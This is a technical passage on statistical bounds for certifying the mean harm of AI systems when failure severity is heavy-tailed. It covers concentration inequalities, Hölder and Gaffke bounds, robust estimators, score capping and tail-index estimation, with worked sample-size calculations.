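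### Several answers to each prompt

Evaluators often sample several answers to the same prompt, because a new answer is easier to get than a new realistic prompt. In 2026, Birrell extended the theorem to such designs, which have n independent values X_i and m further random values Y_ij for each X_i. Birrell applies the result to training generative models, where X_i is a training example and the Y_ij are random noise. In an AI evaluation, X_i can be a prompt and Y_ij the random numbers the model uses to generate its jth answer. These random numbers are independent of the prompt, although the answer is not. The harm of the answer is a function g(X_i, Y_ij), and the evaluator averages it over all nm answers.

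The 2025 theorem does not allow h_i to depend on earlier values. This is too restrictive here because changing the random numbers may barely affect the harm for a harmless prompt but greatly affect it for a dangerous one. The new theorem therefore has two conditions. The first limits how much the expected result, after averaging over the answers, changes when a different prompt replaces X_i. The second limits the effect of changing one answer's random numbers, and this limit may depend on the prompt. The expectation of cosh(λh) must be finite for both effects, and the exponential limits for the answers must also have a finite average over prompts.

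The proof divides each increment V_i into one part for learning the prompt and m parts for learning the answers. The answers are independent once the prompt is fixed, so their limits multiply as before. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the expectation of a product by separate expectations of its factors, then separates the effect of the prompt from that of its answers.

For an average over prompts and answers, the resulting bound has the form

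exp(−n × sup {λt − ξ_X(λ) − terms that shrink as m grows}),

where ξ_X describes how expected harm differs between prompts. The exponent is proportional to the number of prompts, n, and not to the total number of answers, nm. As m increases, the bound approaches the one the evaluator would get by knowing the exact mean harm for each of the n prompts. The variance of the average behaves in the same way:

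variance = (variance between prompts)/n + (average variance within a prompt)/(nm).

More answers per prompt reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the model fails on 10% of its answers to dangerous prompts and never on others. The failure rate per run is then 0.00001, as in the running example. If an evaluator samples one answer to each of a million different prompts, the chance of seeing no failure is about 0.005%. If the evaluator instead samples 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, the number of runs is the same, but there is a 37% chance that none of the prompts is dangerous. In that case no run will fail, however many more answers the evaluator samples to the same prompts. To have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous prompt, the evaluator needs about 30,000 prompts.

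Extra answers are still useful when prompts are scarce. With exponential severity, the mean harm per answer is 0.1 for a dangerous prompt and zero for the others. If the evaluator could sample unlimited answers per prompt, Birrell's bound would require about 122,000 prompts for an error equal to the mean harm, instead of 2.5 million with one answer each. These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts in evaluation sets built from shared templates often aren't.

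With tail index 1.5, the mean harm per answer is 0.3 for a dangerous prompt and still zero for the others, so the variation between prompts remains bounded. But the evaluator has to estimate that 0.3 from sampled answers, whose scores have infinite exponential moments. The condition on the answers therefore fails for every λ above zero, and the theorem gives no bound for any finite number of answers.

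## Bounds that need only a finite moment

Power-law severities violate the light-tail conditions of the previous section, but their moments E[X^p] are still finite for every p below the tail index. Assuming a moment bound, E[X^p] ≤ M_p, is therefore much weaker than assuming a light tail, although we cannot confirm the bound from the scores either.

Under a finite-moment assumption, the number of runs needed depends mostly on which errors the evaluator has to rule out. When harm follows a power law, sample averages far above the mean harm are much more likely than sample averages far below it. The comparisons below use the previous section's target, an error no larger than the mean harm.

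### A Gaussian-type term and a polynomial term

Proofs for light tails bound a moment generating function, which is infinite here. *Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the p-th moment instead. It first shows that the p-th moment of f − E[f] is no larger than that of a sum of independent terms with random signs, one term per run. A known inequality then bounds the moment of this sum using the variances of the terms, which account for many ordinary terms adding up, and their p-th moments, which account for a few very large ones. Finally, Markov's inequality converts the moment bound into a probability bound.

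To state the result, fix all runs except run i and consider how far f deviates from its average over that run. Suppose this deviation has variance at most σ_i² and p-th absolute moment at most b_i, whatever the other scores are, for some p of at least 2. Then for every t > 0

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (C₁Σσ_i²)) + C₂Σb_i / t^p.

The exponential term falls like the tail of a normal distribution and dominates for moderate errors, while the polynomial term dominates for large ones. The constants are large, and at p = 2 the best choice is about 900 for C₁ and 207 for C₂. The moment condition implies a finite variance because it requires a finite moment of order 2 or more, although Li and Liu remark that it includes distributions with infinite variance. Their companion paper, *Concentration Inequalities for General Functions of Heavy-Tailed Random Variables* (2024), also requires finite variance,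 so neither paper covers tail index 1.5.

The requirement "whatever the other scores are" is harmless for an average, because one run's effect on the average doesn't depend on the other runs. For other statistics, Li and Liu call the resulting supremum a major weakness of their approach, because it brings back a kind of boundedness. They avoid the supremum when a function of only the run's old and new scores limits the effect of replacing that run.

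Lei and colleagues start from that condition. They assume that replacing x_i by x_i′ changes f by at most H_i(x_i, x_i′). *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments*, the 2026 conference talk by Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, calls H_i a data-dependent envelope. McDiarmid's inequality would need a constant c_i in its place, but here H_i may be arbitrarily large as long as E[H_i^p] is finite. For p of at least 2 and every z > 0,

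P(|f − E[f]| > z) ≤ c₁ΣE[H_i^p] / z^p + 2 exp(−c₂z² / ΣE[H_i²]).

A January 2026 draft gives the constants as c₁ = 3(1 + 2/p)^p and c₂ = 2/((p + 2)²e^p). At p = 2, c₁ is 12 and c₂ is about 0.017. For the average harm score, H_i is |x_i − x_i′|/n.

Their version for p between 1 and 2 covers infinite variance. In the published form, which Eshima and colleagues restate, it holds for every Q ≥ 1:

P(|f − E[f]| > z) ≤ ΣP(H_i > z/(4Q)) + 2(e × 4^p × Q^(p−1) × ΣE[H_i^p] / z^p)^Q.

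The first sum bounds the probability that any single run has a very large effect. The second term covers all the other runs together and falls faster in z when Q is larger. With tail index 1.5 and the best choices of p and Q, the bound requires roughly 500 billion runs for an error equal to the mean harm.

The probability of a large error, counting both directions, does decay polynomially. Lei and colleagues give the example of a single variable that follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its tail falls as z^(−2), and so does their bound. They also simulated ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear model, on 500 and 1,000 data points with heavy-tailed noise. Over 50,000 repetitions, they divided the chance that the gap between true and observed error exceeds y by the chance that it exceeds 1.5y. This ratio would keep growing with y under a normal tail, but under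 a power law it settles at 1.5 to the power of the tail index. The simulated ratios settled near the predicted values of about 1.6 and 2.4. Only the setting with the lighter tail, where the ratio is about 2.4, has the finite second moment that the theorem for p ≥ 2 requires.

### The price of confidence

Solving the bound for p ≥ 2 for the error gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

|f − E[f]| ≤ A × √ln(4/δ) + B × δ^(−1/p),

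where A depends on the second moments of the H_i and B on their p-th moments. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the Gaussian-type term by only 1.4. At p = 2, it multiplies the polynomial term by √50, or about 7. For an average, that term shrinks like 1/√n when p = 2, so the evaluator needs 50 times as many runs to offset the increase. With p = 4 the factor would be 2.7 instead of 7, but neither Pareto severity has a finite fourth moment.

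An evaluator who needs only an upper bound on mean harm can avoid the polynomial term. That term is needed because a single extreme run can make the average much too high. For an upper bound, this error only makes the certificate more cautious, because the certificate is wrong only when the average is too low.

### Underestimates are exponentially unlikely

*Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) studies how far a learning algorithm's true error can exceed its error on the training data when the loss has a finite moment of order 1 + ε, with ε at most 1. The gap shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), where n is the number of training examples. This result relies on an inequality showing that an average of variables with a known upper limit is exponentially unlikely to lie far above its expectation, even if the variables can be hugely negative.

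Harm scores have the opposite shape, with a known minimum of zero and no maximum, so the evaluator applies the inequality to −X. Let p be above 1 and at most 2, and suppose E[X^p] ≤ M_p. Then for every t > 0

P(E[X] − average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p) × n × t^(p/(p−1)) / M_p^(1/(p−1))).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a certificate. With confidence 1 − δ,

E[X] ≤ average + M_p^(1/p) × (p/(p − 1) × ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

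At p = 2, the margin is √(2M₂ ln(1/δ)/n). The margin depends on the confidence level only through a logarithm, even when the variance is infinite. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 2.3 times as many runs for the same margin, instead of the 50 times it would take if the number of runs grew in proportion to 1/δ.

The short proof for an average uses the moment generating function at negative arguments. It is always finite there because, for λ > 0 and X ≥ 0, exp(−λX) lies between 0 and 1 no matter how severe the failure is. The remaining task is to show that E[exp(−λX)] isn't much larger than exp(−λE[X]).

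For every u ≥ 0 and p between 1 and 2,

exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p.

Both sides equal 1 at u = 0. The right side minus the left has slope −1 + u^(p−1) + exp(−u). When u is at most 1, u^(p−1) is at least u and exp(−u) is at least 1 − u, so the slope is not negative. When u is above 1, u^(p−1) alone is at least 1. Substituting u = λX, taking expectations and using 1 + y ≤ exp(y) gives

E[exp(−λX)] ≤ exp(−λE[X] + λ^p M_p/p).

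Multiplying over n independent runs and applying Markov's inequality, as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, yields

P(E[X] − average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nλt + nλ^p M_p/p).

The exponent is smallest at λ = (t/M_p)^(1/(p−1)), which gives the stated bound. The argument fails if scores have no lower bound, for example because the evaluator subtracts a run's benefits from its harm.

Learning theorists had one-sided bounds of this kind earlier. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, trace them to a 1998 book by Vladimir Vapnik, whose proofs they consider incorrect or incomplete. The mean of a nonnegative score is the area under its exceedance curve, so their own proof bounds the relative error of the observed exceedance rate at every threshold and then integrates over the thresholds. The moment bound limits the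 area beyond the highest threshold, where the observations give no useful information.

### Beyond averages

Eshima and colleagues extended Aminian's exponential bound to general statistics. Let D_k be the distance from f to the highest value that f could reach if only run k changed. If the expectations of D_k^p, taken over run k alone, add up to at most V for every value of the other runs, then

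P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p) × t^(p/(p−1)) / V^(1/(p−1))).

For a certificate, f is the negative of the average score. As run k varies, f is highest when that run causes no harm, so D_k = X_k/n and V is at most n × M_p/n^p. Substituting this bound on V gives Aminian's bound with the same constants.

The harder part of their proof is combining the effects of the runs when f is not a sum. They reweight the distribution of the n scores in proportion to exp(βf). The logarithm of E[exp(β(f − E[f]))] then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original distribution from the reweighted one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They prove that this divergence is at most the largest possible sum of n simpler divergences, each obtained by reweighting one run with the others fixed. The usual method swaps the two distributions in the divergence, which weakens the bound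 by a constant factor. This loss vanishes at p = 2, but at p = 1.2 using the usual method directly would require 3,125 times as many runs for an average.

The independent runs can come from different distributions. If 60% of them are chats and 40% are coding tasks, with both percentages fixed in advance, the certificate applies to the mean harm of that mixture, and the moment bound only has to hold for the mixture's average moment.

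The general theorem also covers an evaluator who tests many versions of a system on the same prompts and recommends the one with the lowest average. That average is probably too low, since the evaluator picked it for being low. If the number of versions is finite, the evaluator can account for this by dividing δ among them. With 100 versions, ln(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 7.6, so the same margin takes about 2.5 times as many runs. For an infinite family, such as all settings of an adjustable filter, Eshima and colleagues add a term that measures how closely the family's scores can match random signs.

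To show that a new model causes less harm than an old one, an evaluator needs only an upper bound on the new model's harm and a lower bound on the old model's. The lower bound requires no assumption about the tail.

### How many runs a heavy tail costs

Suppose the evaluator knows E[X^p] exactly and wants a margin equal to the mean harm. Since the mean is r × E[S] and E[X^p] is r × E[S^p], where S is the severity of a failure, solving for n gives

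n = (ln(1/δ)/r) × (p/(p − 1)) × (E[S^p]/E[S]^p)^(1/(p−1)).

The first factor is the number of clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate of r. The other two form a severity factor that doesn't depend on how rare failures are or on the unit of harm. If failures become ten times rarer, the evaluator needs ten times as many runs, just as when bounding the failure rate itself.

With tail index 2.5, E[S] = 5/3 and E[S²] = 5. At p = 2, the severity factor is 2 × 5/(25/9) = 3.6, and n is about 1.1 million. With index 1.5, p must be below 1.5. E[S^p] grows without bound as p approaches 1.5, as does the exponent 1/(p − 1) as p approaches 1, so the best choice is in between, at about 1.2, where the factor is 26 and n is about 7.7 million.

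| Severity of a failure | Severity factor | Runs for an error equal to mean harm | Runs for an error of a tenth of mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 | 600,000 | 60 million |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| Pareto, index 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 million | 110 million |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 26 | 7.7 million | 62 billion |

The exponential severity requires slightly more samples than the Pareto severity with index 2.5, despite its lighter tail. At p = 2, the severity distribution affects the sample count only through the ratio E[S²]/E[S]². This ratio is higher for the exponential because many of its severities are close to zero, which makes them more spread out relative to their mean.

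When the variance is infinite, a precise estimate takes many more runs. Reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies n by 10^(p/(p−1)), which is 100 at p = 2 and a million at p = 1.2. With index 1.5, a larger p is better for precision, and p = 1.4 gives the 62 billion runs in the table. The evaluator must choose p before seeing the scores.

For index 2.5, the next table compares these runs with the two-sided results. Chebyshev's inequality is a benchmark because it also needs only the variance. It limits the chance of an error of at least t, in either direction, to the variance of X divided by nt².

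| Bound, at p = 2 | Errors it limits | Runs, δ = 0.05 | Runs, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | both directions | 840 million | 37 billion |
| Lei and colleagues | both directions | 110 million | 4.3 billion |
| Chebyshev | both directions | 3.6 million | 180 million |
| Aminian; Eshima and colleagues | underestimates only | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |

The newer two-sided bounds need more runs than Chebyshev's here because, at p = 2, their polynomial terms contain the same variance as Chebyshev's bound, multiplied by a large constant. A higher p helps when the evaluator wants more confidence, but even with p near 2.4, Lei and colleagues' bound needs about 590 million runs at δ = 0.001, more than Chebyshev's does. The newer bounds have an advantage for statistics more complicated than an average and for tails with more finite moments.

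### A clean record and Hölder's inequality

If no run fails, the evaluator can get a better certificate from an older inequality. Let Z equal 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise. A run without a failure has a score of zero, so X = X × Z. Hölder's inequality limits the expectation of a product by the moments of its factors:

E[X] = E[X × Z] ≤ E[X^p]^(1/p) × E[Z]^((p−1)/p) ≤ M_p^(1/p) × r^((p−1)/p).

After n clean runs, the failure rate r is at most about ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. Hence

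E[X] ≤ M_p^(1/p) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

This is the one-sided certificate for an average of zero, without the factor p/(p − 1) inside the brackets. Removing that factor divides the bound by 1.41 at p = 2 and by 1.35 at p = 1.2. Reaching the same bound therefore takes half as many clean runs at p = 2 and a sixth as many at p = 1.2. With M₂ = 0.00005, the true value for index 2.5, a million clean runs give an upper bound of 0.0000122 by Hölder's inequality and 0.0000173 by the general theorem.

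No valid method can report less than Hölder's bound after a clean record, unless it randomizes its answer. Consider a system whose failure rate is just below the rate that n clean runs exclude, and whose failures all have the largest severity that M_p allows. Its mean harm almost equals Hölder's bound, yet it produces a clean record with probability slightly above δ. A method that always reported a smaller number after a clean record would therefore be wrong about this system with probability above δ. Better mathematics cannot improve the slow rate n^(−(p−1)/p) without a stronger assumption. To halve the bound, an evaluator needs four times as many clean runs at p = 2 and 64 times as many at p = 1.2.

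The same argument works when some runs fail, if the evaluator replaces ln(1/δ)/n with the Clopper–Pearson bound on r. Ten failures in a million runs give r ≤ 0.0000170, and with M₂ = 0.00005, the Hölder bound on mean harm is 0.0000291. The general theorem gives about 0.0000340 on average for index 2.5. But the Hölder bound doesn't use the severity of the observed failures, so as runs increase it levels off at 0.0000224 instead of converging to the mean harm of 0.0000167. At ten million runs with 100 failures, the general theorem already gives the tighter bound, about 0.0000221 against 0.0000243.

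### How much the assumption contributes

All these numbers assume that the evaluator knows the exact value of E[X^p], which equals r × E[S^p] and so already includes the failure rate as a factor. In the Pareto examples, this value nearly answers the question before testing begins. Every failure has a severity of at least 1, so X is never larger than X^p, and mean harm is at most M_p.

For index 2.5, that gives a bound of 0.00005. After 1.1 million runs, the one-sided certificate averages 0.0000333, so the runs lower the bound by only a third. For index 1.5 and p = 1.2, M_p is also 0.00005, but the certificate after 7.7 million runs averages 0.00006, so the evaluator would do better to report the assumption itself. The runs are worthwhile only when there are enough to make the margin a small fraction of the mean harm.

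A more cautious assumption requires more data. If the evaluator assumes only that E[X²] is at most 4, Hölder's bound after a million clean runs is 0.0035, about 200 times the mean harm with index 2.5. Reducing the one-sided margin to that mean harm would take 86 billion runs.

The required n is proportional to M_p^(1/(p−1)). If the assumed M_p is ten times the true value, the evaluator needs ten times as many runs for the same margin at p = 2, but 100,000 times as many at p = 1.2. An evaluator who believes that severity has infinite variance therefore needs quite precise estimates of its lower moments, which are hard to get from rare failures.

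Part of this problem disappears if the evaluator can limit the severity of failures separately from their frequency. Suppose E[S^p] is at most m_p for a run that fails. Then M_p can be r × m_p, and Hölder's inequality becomes

E[X] ≤ r × m_p^(1/p).

After n runs without a failure, mean harm is at most m_p^(1/p) × ln(1/δ)/n, where m_p bounds the average of X^p among failures. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n for every p. With m₂ = 5 and δ = 0.05, a million clean runs limit mean harm to 0.0000067. Bounding X^p among failures is a stronger assumption than bounding E[X^p] over all runs, because it also limits the severity of kinds of failure too rare to have appeared. A hidden failure that occurs once in ten million runs and costs a billion dollars would violate the assumption if it were the system's only failure. The next section discusses where such limits come from.

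### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

When data have heavy tails, statisticians often replace the average with an estimator that one extreme score cannot dominate. Median-of-means, which goes back to a 1983 book by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin, divides the runs into K equal blocks, averages each block and reports the median of the K averages. An extreme run distorts only its own block's average, and the median is far off only if at least half of the block averages are.

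This gives high confidence in both directions. If the blocks are large enough that Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a bad block to 1/4, the chance that a majority of the K independent blocks are too high is at most (√3/2)^K, and the same bound holds for too low. The bound is 4.9% with 21 blocks and below 0.1% with 49. For index 2.5 and an error equal to the mean harm, the method needs about 15 million runs at δ = 0.05 in each direction and 35 million at δ = 0.001. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the plain average takes fewer runs at δ = 0.05 (3.6 million) but far more at δ = 0.001 (180 million), because the number of runs it requires grows polynomially in 1/δ instead of logarithmically.

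Rare failures cause a different problem. Suppose the evaluator divides 300,000 runs into 21 blocks of about 14,300. At a failure rate of r = 0.00001, the evaluation contains three failures on average, and each block has an 87% chance of containing none. If at least 11 blocks contain no failures, the median is zero, however much the failures in the other blocks cost. This happens in all but about two in 100,000 evaluations. The evaluator would need about 1.5 million runs to give each block an even chance of containing a failure.

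The theory allows for this, because a guarantee consists of an estimate and a margin. For underestimates, Eshima and colleagues prove that with K blocks, where K is odd and at least ln(1/δ)/ln(2/√3), the median-of-means estimate falls short of the mean by at most

M_p^(1/p) × (p ln(4)/(p − 1) × K/n)^((p−1)/p).

With M₂ = 0.00005, 300,000 runs and 21 blocks, median-of-means has a margin of 0.0000985. If its estimate is zero, adding this margin still gives a valid upper bound on the mean harm, which is 0.0000167. An evaluator who left out the margin would report no harm. With the same runs, assumption and confidence, the plain average has a margin of 0.0000316, and its upper bound averages 0.0000483. Median-of-means needs almost ten times as many runs to match the plain average's margin.

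Eshima and colleagues also show that the median-of-means estimate concentrates exponentially around its own expectation. They point to uses of this result in optimization, where researchers control an estimator's bias separately. For rare failures, the bias is the whole problem, because the estimate's expectation is close to zero when most blocks contain no failures.

Olivier Catoni proposed another estimator in 2012. It keeps all runs together but reduces the influence of large scores. The estimate is the number θ that solves

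ψ(α(X₁ − θ)) + … + ψ(α(Xₙ − θ)) = 0,

where ψ(u) = ln(1 + u + u²/2) for u ≥ 0 and ψ(−u) = −ψ(u). If ψ(u) were simply u, the solution would be the average. Near zero ψ(u) is almost equal to u, so small scores count nearly in full, while for large u it grows only logarithmically. The evaluator sets the scale α from an assumed limit v on the variance, at about √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nv)). In each direction, the error then exceeds about √(2v ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ.

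Catoni's estimator can give a nonzero estimate even when failures are rare. If three of 300,000 runs fail with severity 1, and v = 0.00005, it gives about 0.0000096, close to the average of 0.00001. Its margin against underestimates is practically the same as the plain average's at p = 2, because the variance almost equals E[X²] when failures are rare. Its benefit is that an extreme run raises the certificate less. It needs a finite variance, so it can't be used when the index is 1.5, and no estimator can generally achieve this kind of error rate under weaker moment assumptions (Eshima et al.).

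Reducing the influence of an extreme run can also hide evidence against the assumed moment bound. In a million runs with v = 0.00005, a failure of severity 100 adds 0.0001 to the average but only about 0.000019 to Catoni's estimate. A single score above 32 in those runs is enough to reject E[X²] ≤ 0.00005 at the 5% level. An evaluator should test the moment bound on the raw scores before using any of these estimators, and withdraw the certificate if the test rejects the bound.

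## Capping harm scores and justifying a bound on their tail

An evaluator who cannot defend a moment bound can still certify part of the mean harm by capping the scores, which replaces each harm score X by min(X, B) for a cap B chosen before the evaluation. Mean harm then splits into

E[X] = E[min(X, B)] + E[(X − B)₊],

where (X − B)₊ is the amount by which the score exceeds the cap, or zero if it doesn't. Capped scores lie between 0 and B, so independent runs can bound the capped mean, E[min(X, B)], without any assumption about the tail. The remainder, E[(X − B)₊], is the harm that the cap hides. By the Bahadur–Savage theorem, no number of runs can bound it without such an assumption.

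### Choosing the cap

If E[X^p] ≤ M_p for some p above 1, then

E[(X − B)₊] ≤ M_p / B^(p−1).

When X exceeds B, X/B is above 1, so X − B is less than X × (X/B)^(p−1) = X^p/B^(p−1). Taking expectations gives the bound. Maximizing (x − B)/x^p over all x gives a tighter version, which multiplies the bound by (p − 1)^(p−1)/p^p, or 1/4 at p = 2.

In the running example with tail index 2.5, M₂ is 0.00005, so even the simple bound limits the remainder above B = 1,000 to 0.00000005, or 0.3% of the mean harm. With tail index 1.5 and p = 1.2, the same bound is 0.0000126, or 42% of the mean harm, although the true remainder is 2% of the mean.

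A higher cap leaves less harm above it but loosens the bound on the capped mean. After n runs without a failure, the 95% bound on the capped mean is about 3.0 × B/n, as the next subsection shows. With a million such runs and M₂ = 0.00005, a cap of 1,000 gives a bound of 0.0030 on the capped mean and almost zero on the remainder. A cap of 2 gives bounds of 0.0000060 and 0.0000063, a total of about 0.0000122.

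That total equals the Hölder bound from the previous section. The same is true for any p if the evaluator uses the best cap after a clean record, which is ((p − 1)/p) × (M_p × n/ln(1/δ))^(1/p). Capping therefore doesn't loosen the bound for an evaluator who knows M_p. Without M_p, an evaluator can still report the capped mean and say that it doesn't cover harm beyond B.

### Gaffke's bound

McDiarmid's inequality would certify the capped mean, but its margin for a million runs is 0.00122 × B. Gaffke's method gives a much smaller one. It has three steps:

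1. Add one imaginary run with a score of B to the n real ones.
2. Give the n + 1 runs random weights that add up to 1, by drawing an independent exponential variable for each run and dividing it by their total.
3. Keep the scores fixed and find the value that the weighted average stays below with probability 1 − δ over the random weights. This value is the upper bound.

The weights serve only to define the bound, which a computer can calculate without simulating them.

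Gaffke conjectured that the underlying test is valid, and Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved it in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent nonnegative variables with means of at most 1, and let D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ be the random weights. For fixed values of the Z's, let K be the probability that D₁Z₁ + … + DₙZₙ is at most 1. They proved that K is a valid p-value, meaning that K is at most α with probability at most α, for every n and every α.

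To apply this to harm, suppose the capped mean is at least m, and let Z be (B − min(X, B))/(B − m). Then Z is nonnegative because of the cap, and Z has a mean of at most 1. Rearranging the sum shows that K is the chance that the weighted average, including the imaginary run, reaches m. The test rejects every m for which this chance is at most δ, and Gaffke's upper bound is the smallest such m. The scores need no lower limit, so the argument also covers net harm, which can be negative, such as the incremental loss against a baseline that Srivastava recommends reporting.

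For yes-or-no scores, where every failure scores B, the runs that matter are the k failures and the imaginary run. Their combined weight has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so the bound is B times the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate. If no run fails, only the imaginary run counts. Its weight exceeds w with probability (1 − w)^n, which gives

E[min(X, B)] ≤ B × (1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ 3.0 × B/n.

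Reaching a target t therefore takes about 3B/t clean runs. If B = 1,000 and t = 0.0000167, the mean harm with tail index 2.5, this is about 180 million runs, compared with 300,000 to exclude a failure rate of 0.00001. A system that fails at that rate would fail about 1,800 times in 180 million runs, so the runs would not all be clean. But as long as the observed scores are far below the cap, Gaffke's bound is close to the average score plus a margin of 3.0 × B/n, and 180 million runs still bring that margin down to t.

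Gaffke's bound takes account of how severe the observed failures were, unlike a bound on the failure rate multiplied by B. Suppose the cap is 10 and a million runs contain ten failures: eight with a score of 1.5, one with a score of 4 and one with a score of 7.

| Method | 95% upper bound on the capped mean |
|---|---|
| McDiarmid | 0.0123 |
| Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate, times B | 0.00017 |
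| Gaffke | 0.000058 |

The average of these scores is 0.000023, and the true capped mean with tail index 1.5 is 0.0000237.

Ming and colleagues prove that Gaffke's interval is efficient in three senses as the number of runs, n, grows. At a fixed confidence level, its width approaches that of the usual normal interval, which has no finite-sample guarantee. Its limiting width is also the best possible when the allowed error probability shrinks exponentially in n, and when it shrinks more slowly than that. Ming and colleagues know of no other interval with all three properties.

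When failures are rare, these benefits appear only at larger sample sizes. With B = 1,000 and tail index 2.5, the term 3.0 × B/n stays larger than the normal margin until n reaches roughly 70 billion. At smaller n, the bound depends mostly on the cap.

Ming and colleagues construct a valid interval that is never wider than Gaffke's and sometimes narrower, but they expect little practical gain from it. For lower bounds on nonnegative scores, *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) shows that any better method would have to use a different ranking of samples from least to most harmful. Both the validity proof and this result require independent runs.

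*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides Python and R software for the method. The algorithm groups equal scores, so it takes less than a millisecond for any number of runs. The upper end of its two-sided 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound. Abraham also calculated how often several 95% intervals contain the true mean, given 30 observations and possible scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Gaffke's interval contained it at least 95.4% of the time for every distribution on a fine grid, while Student's t interval contained it as little as 31% of the time for some.

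### Limits built into the deployment

Choosing a cap requires no justification, because it only defines what the certificate covers. A claim that no harm exceeds B, or that M_p has a particular value, does need to be justified. Zhu and Duchi point out that a credible limit of either kind may be unavailable when scores are highly skewed. For AI systems, the most direct source of such a limit is a control on what the system can do, such as a ceiling on transactions or restricted permissions.

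A ceiling supports a value of B only if it limits the same quantity as the harm score. If each refund is at most $500 but an agent can issue forty in one run, the harm of a run can reach $20,000. The evaluator therefore needs a ceiling on the total per run. If the agent can start other agents, the ceiling must cover what they spend too.

The limit can also fail. In an earlier example, a million clean runs and a $500 limit gave an upper bound of $0.0015 on mean harm per run. If one run in ten million gets past the limit and loses $1 million, those losses alone add $0.10 to the mean, about 67 times the bound. Testing the whole system would rarely reveal this, but engineers can test the limit by submitting oversized transactions themselves instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake. They can also check the code that enforces the limit.

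Restricting an agent's permissions removes some kinds of harm rather than limiting the amount of harm. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a database, but it can still disclose what it reads. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a framework for insuring AI agents, found that 93.1% of the public cyber incidents it classified involved exposure of private data or secrets and 26.6% involved operational disruption, with some involving both. The framework does not assume that AI agents will fail in these proportions, but if they did, removing write access would leave the more common kind of loss possible. A leaked password could also give someone access to systems that the agent was not allowed to use.

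Limits per user or per run do not prevent many runs from failing together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models AI services with capped usage, describes a prompt-injection exploit (an input that hijacks the model) that spreads through connected tools and raises severity for all users at once. As Srivastava notes, the expected total loss is still the sum of the expected losses, even when the losses are not independent. But a million test runs from before the exploit existed are weak evidence of mean harm after it spreads.

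The worst harm that a red team finds is a lower limit on the worst possible harm. Red teaming therefore can't bound the upper end of the severity distribution, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that it can by revealing the most damaging things a system can be made to do. If a system resists ten thousand independent attacks, the evaluator can conclude that attacks drawn in the same way succeed less than about once in 3,300 attempts, but can't tell how much harm a successful attack would do.

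### Estimating a tail from fifty losses

Where no control limits harm, an evaluator can try to estimate the tail from past losses. Suppose that above some threshold u, losses follow a power law with index a. Then ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, so the average of these logarithms estimates 1/a. The Hill estimator, published in 1975, applies this to the k largest losses, with the smallest of them as the threshold:

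estimated a = 1 / [average of ln(Xᵢ/u) over the k largest losses].

The estimate of a has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold, or 14% for k = 50. If 50 losses above a fixed threshold give an estimate of 1.5, and the power law holds exactly, the 95% interval for a is 1.11 to 1.94.

Mean harm varies widely across this range. The average of losses above u is u × a/(a − 1), which is 2.1u at an index a of 1.94 and 9.8u at 1.11. The chance that such a loss exceeds 1,000u is about 300 times as high at 1.11 as at 1.94. These 50 losses also don't justify a moment bound with p = 1.2, because that moment is infinite if the index is 1.11.

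Overestimating the tail index is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes catastrophes look too rare. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) therefore multiplies the Hill estimate, which uses the k largest losses, by 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The probability that the reduced estimate is still too high falls roughly as exp(−k × (−θ − ln(1 − θ))). Among estimators that use the same k losses and don't depend on the unit of measurement, none achieves this rate with less bias. For an exact power law and k = 50, reducing the estimate by 22% keeps the chance of overestimating the index at 5%, so an estimate of 1.5 becomes 1.17.

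These guarantees apply to each distribution separately as the sample grows. Gösgens and colleagues show that no useful estimator has a guarantee that holds for all power-law tails at once. They give any distribution a heavier tail that starts so far out that n observations almost never reach it, like the hidden failure that prevents an upper bound on the mean.

The peaks-over-threshold method does not assume that the power law already holds exactly at the threshold. For a large class of distributions, the amount W by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

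P(W > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, and the moment of order p is finite only if ξ is below 1/p. At ξ = 0, the distribution is exponential.

The analyst now has to estimate two parameters, which makes the index less certain. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If 50 losses give ξ = 0.67, again an index of 1.5, the standard error is 0.24 and the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.20 to 1.13, which corresponds to an index between 0.89 and 4.9. With an index of 0.89 even the mean is infinite, while with 4.9 the variance is finite and the tail causes little trouble.

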